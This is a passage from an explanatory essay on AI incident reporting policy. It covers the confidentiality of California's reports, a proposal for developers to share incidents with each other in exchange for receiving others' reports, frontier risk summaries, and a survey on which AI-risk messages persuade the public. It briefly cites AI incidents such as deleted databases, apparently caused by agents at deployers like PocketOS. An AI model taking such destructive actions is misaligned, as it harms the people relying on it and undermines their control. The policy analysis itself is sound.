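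Keeping incident reports confidential, as California does, makes reporting less damaging for a developer but prevents its peers from learning from the incidents. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues propose a compromise in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024). Developers would share incidents and near misses with the government, independent experts and each other, but a developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own. This would give companies a reason to take part and prevent free-riding.

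The proposal would do less for deployers. A small business like PocketOS doesn't develop frontier models, so it would have nothing to contribute and would not be a recipient. Kolt and colleagues would also share each model's usage statistics only with governments. Other developers would learn about the failures but not the number of uses, so a government would have to calculate the failure rates and pass them on.

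Confidentiality may also reduce the pressure on other companies to act. Some of the improvement that followed OSHA's press releases probably came from employers' fear of appearing in one. If nobody outside the scheme can identify the company that had the incident, its peers may learn about the danger but have less reason to fear bad publicity.

### Vivid harms, severe harms and the wording of warnings

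A system built around incidents will produce many warnings about harms that have already happened, such as deleted databases, but none about an AI-assisted pandemic until it is too late. Incident reports therefore need to be combined with test results and other evidence about harms that haven't occurred. California already requires some of this. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that large frontier developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, but signatories of the Paris Call agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their model evaluations in a standard format, which peers could read.

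The wording of a warning may also affect whether people take a severe but unfamiliar risk seriously. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,063 people in the United States. The researchers wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. The researchers wanted to find messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician.

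Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about threats to humanity's survival scored lowest overall. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about concrete harms close to people's lives. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to dangers nobody has experienced.

However, messages about concrete harms were not always more persuasive than messages about catastrophic ones. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while messages about inequality, which affects people now, were more often among the least persuasive. A vivid message about a person whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real did badly enough to lower the average for mental health. Similarly, in the vaccine trial, a dramatic story about a sick infant did not make parents more willing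 to vaccinate.

The method also only ranks messages against each other, so even the top-ranked message might persuade nobody to act, or the lowest-ranked might persuade some people. Several of the researchers work for organisations that run campaigns, which gives them an interest in finding effective messages, though that doesn't make the ranking wrong.

Most importantly, the study concerns the public, not AI developers. Choosing a message that might lead to a petition is very different from deciding whether to delay a product or restrict an agent's access. People who build AI also know far more about it, and some developers already test for biological weapons risks without an incident to prompt them. So a warning about existential risk that fails with the public could still persuade a developer's safety team, and a story about a child might have little effect on an engineer who needs to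 know which permission to remove.
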